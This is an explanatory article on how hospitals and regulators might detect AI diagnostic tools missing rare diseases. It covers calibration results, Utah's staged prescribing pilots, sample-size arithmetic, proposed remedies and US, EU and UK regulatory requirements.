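GPT-6 Sol's probabilities were close to its accuracy, and a hospital that accepted only answers with a probability of 90% or higher would have covered 44% of cases without a mistake. But there were only 23 such answers, so their true accuracy could be as low as about 86%. The researchers also didn't separate the cases by prevalence.

The list of options made the task easier and hid a serious weakness. In 18 other cases, the correct diagnosis was not on the list, and GPT-6 Sol never chose "None of the above" when Madrid-García and colleagues added it as an option. A model that can't tell when the right answer is missing would be of little help to the boy if its list contained only common complaints.

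A threshold that works on one task may fail on another. Jev's answers at 90% or higher were correct 98.5% of the time on Spanish medical exam questions in rheumatology, but only 84.6% of the time on these cases. The hospital therefore has to check the threshold on the kind of patients it will see, and check it again when the developer changes the model.

### What 500 reviewed cases can show

Utah is testing staged monitoring. In October 2026, it allowed Nolla Health to begin piloting an AI app that issues first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The app handles only mild to moderate acne and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026).

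ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. The app then prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, for up to 500 patients.
3. After that, a physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a person.

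To move to the next stage, the company needs at least 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

This is a cautious design for a low-risk treatment, but it would reveal very little about rare diseases. If a tool's true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. With 500 cases, that chance is still 5% when e is about 0.6%, so a tool with a perfect record could still make up to about 600 mistakes in every 100,000 patients. The 95% agreement rule is much looser, since it would allow 25 disagreements in 500 cases.

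Those mistakes could include every patient with a rare disease. For example, the small facial growths of tuberous sclerosis, a rare genetic disease that can also cause seizures and kidney tumours, can look like acne. The next table shows how likely a review is to include even one patient with a given disease:

| How often the disease appears | Chance of at least one patient in 500 visits | Visits needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
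|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 visits | 39% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 visits | 5% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 visits | 0.5% | about 300,000 |

If physicians review only 10% of cases, ten times as many visits are needed. The reviewer also has to recognise the disease. If reviewers did no better than the unaided physicians in the RareLens study (36.9%), a disease that appears once in 10,000 visits would need about 81,000 fully reviewed visits for a 95% chance that anyone noticed it at least once. Even then, one patient isn't enough to tell whether the tool misses 10% of such cases or 90%.

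Stricter thresholds help only a little. In another Utah pilot, where the company Legion uses AI to renew prescriptions, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Even a perfect record over those 1,250 requests would be consistent with an error rate of 0.24%, and a group of 1,250 patients would have only a 12% chance of including someone with a 1-in-10,000 disease.

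Agreement with physicians is also a poor measure of whether a diagnosis is right, because when the doctor and the tool make the same mistake, it counts as a success.

### Ways to find the missing cases

The fastest remedy is to add test cases to the system. Each month and after every update, a hospital could send the tool 60 written cases of rare diseases, mixed with ordinary ones. If it missed none, the hospital could be fairly confident that the tool's miss rate on cases like these was below 5%. The cases would have to resemble the hospital's own notes, since a textbook description of McArdle disease is much easier to recognize than a mother's account of dark urine after a race. These tests measure only the tool, so to learn whether doctors catch its mistakes, the hospital would also have to show them some of the cases and prevent anyone from ordering treatment for the invented patients.

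Clinics could also pool their results. If 100 clinics with 10,000 visits a year each used the same tool, together they would see about 100 patients a year with a 1-in-10,000 disease, enough to estimate the miss rate to within about 10 percentage points. Each clinic would have to record which version of the tool it used and what the tool suggested at the first visit, before anyone knew the diagnosis.

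The third remedy is to follow patients whose diagnosis later changes. When a specialist diagnoses McArdle disease, someone should look up what the tool suggested when the patient first complained of aching legs. This would catch mistakes that both the first doctor and the tool made, which a review at the time can't catch.

Checking first visits against later diagnoses is slow. The median diagnostic delay for the McArdle patients in Cleveland was 11 years, whereas the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla's pilot 12 months. Early results would also look too good, because the patients with the longest delays would still have the wrong diagnosis. The agreement lets Nolla share data with state-vetted outside auditors only after removing patients' identities, so auditors would need a code that links the first visit to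 a diagnosis made years later by a different doctor.

Hospitals should also track false alarms by counting the tests that doctors order because of the tool and how many of those tests find a disease. Otherwise, the tool could improve its record on rare diseases simply by naming more of them.

### Do regulators ask for results by rarity?

In the United States, the checks needed depend largely on whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats the software as a medical device. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) explains which software is not a device. Broadly, such software must use ordinary medical information rather than images or signals, give recommendations to a health professional, and let that person review the reasons for them. Software that advises patients directly or analyses genetic sequences is a device.

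A tool that reads a boy's history and suggests growing pains to his doctor could therefore fall outside device regulation, but it would be regulated if it also analysed his DNA.

The FDA has also become more lenient about software that gives a single answer instead of a list of options. Its 2022 guidance treated such software as a device, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. Under the 2026 version, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate". One of the agency's examples is software that gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable".

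In the earlier example, a model that gave base rates too much weight put the boy's chance of McArdle disease at 0.3% instead of 7%. If developers relied on the model's own probabilities to check its list of diagnoses, the same error that crowds out a rare disease would also make leaving it off the list look acceptable.

The FDA recommends that developers describe their validation studies, including any groups of patients for whom the software is untested or its performance varies widely. This is the closest the FDA comes to asking for results by disease rarity. People with rare diseases could reasonably count as such a group, but the recommendation doesn't mention rarity and isn't binding. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that the FDA also withdrew separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January 2026.

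In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021 and requires clinical evidence before sale and monitoring afterwards. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. It requires developers to state a system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. The act originally set August 2027 as the start date for these duties in medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028. Neither law specifically requires developers to report accuracy separately for common and rare diseases.

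Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency doesn't appear to require it either. Stricter monitoring rules, in force in Great Britain since June 2025, require manufacturers to collect data on devices in use and report serious incidents. But someone has to recognise an incident before a manufacturer can report it, and nothing appears to have gone wrong when a boy goes home with a diagnosis of growing pains.
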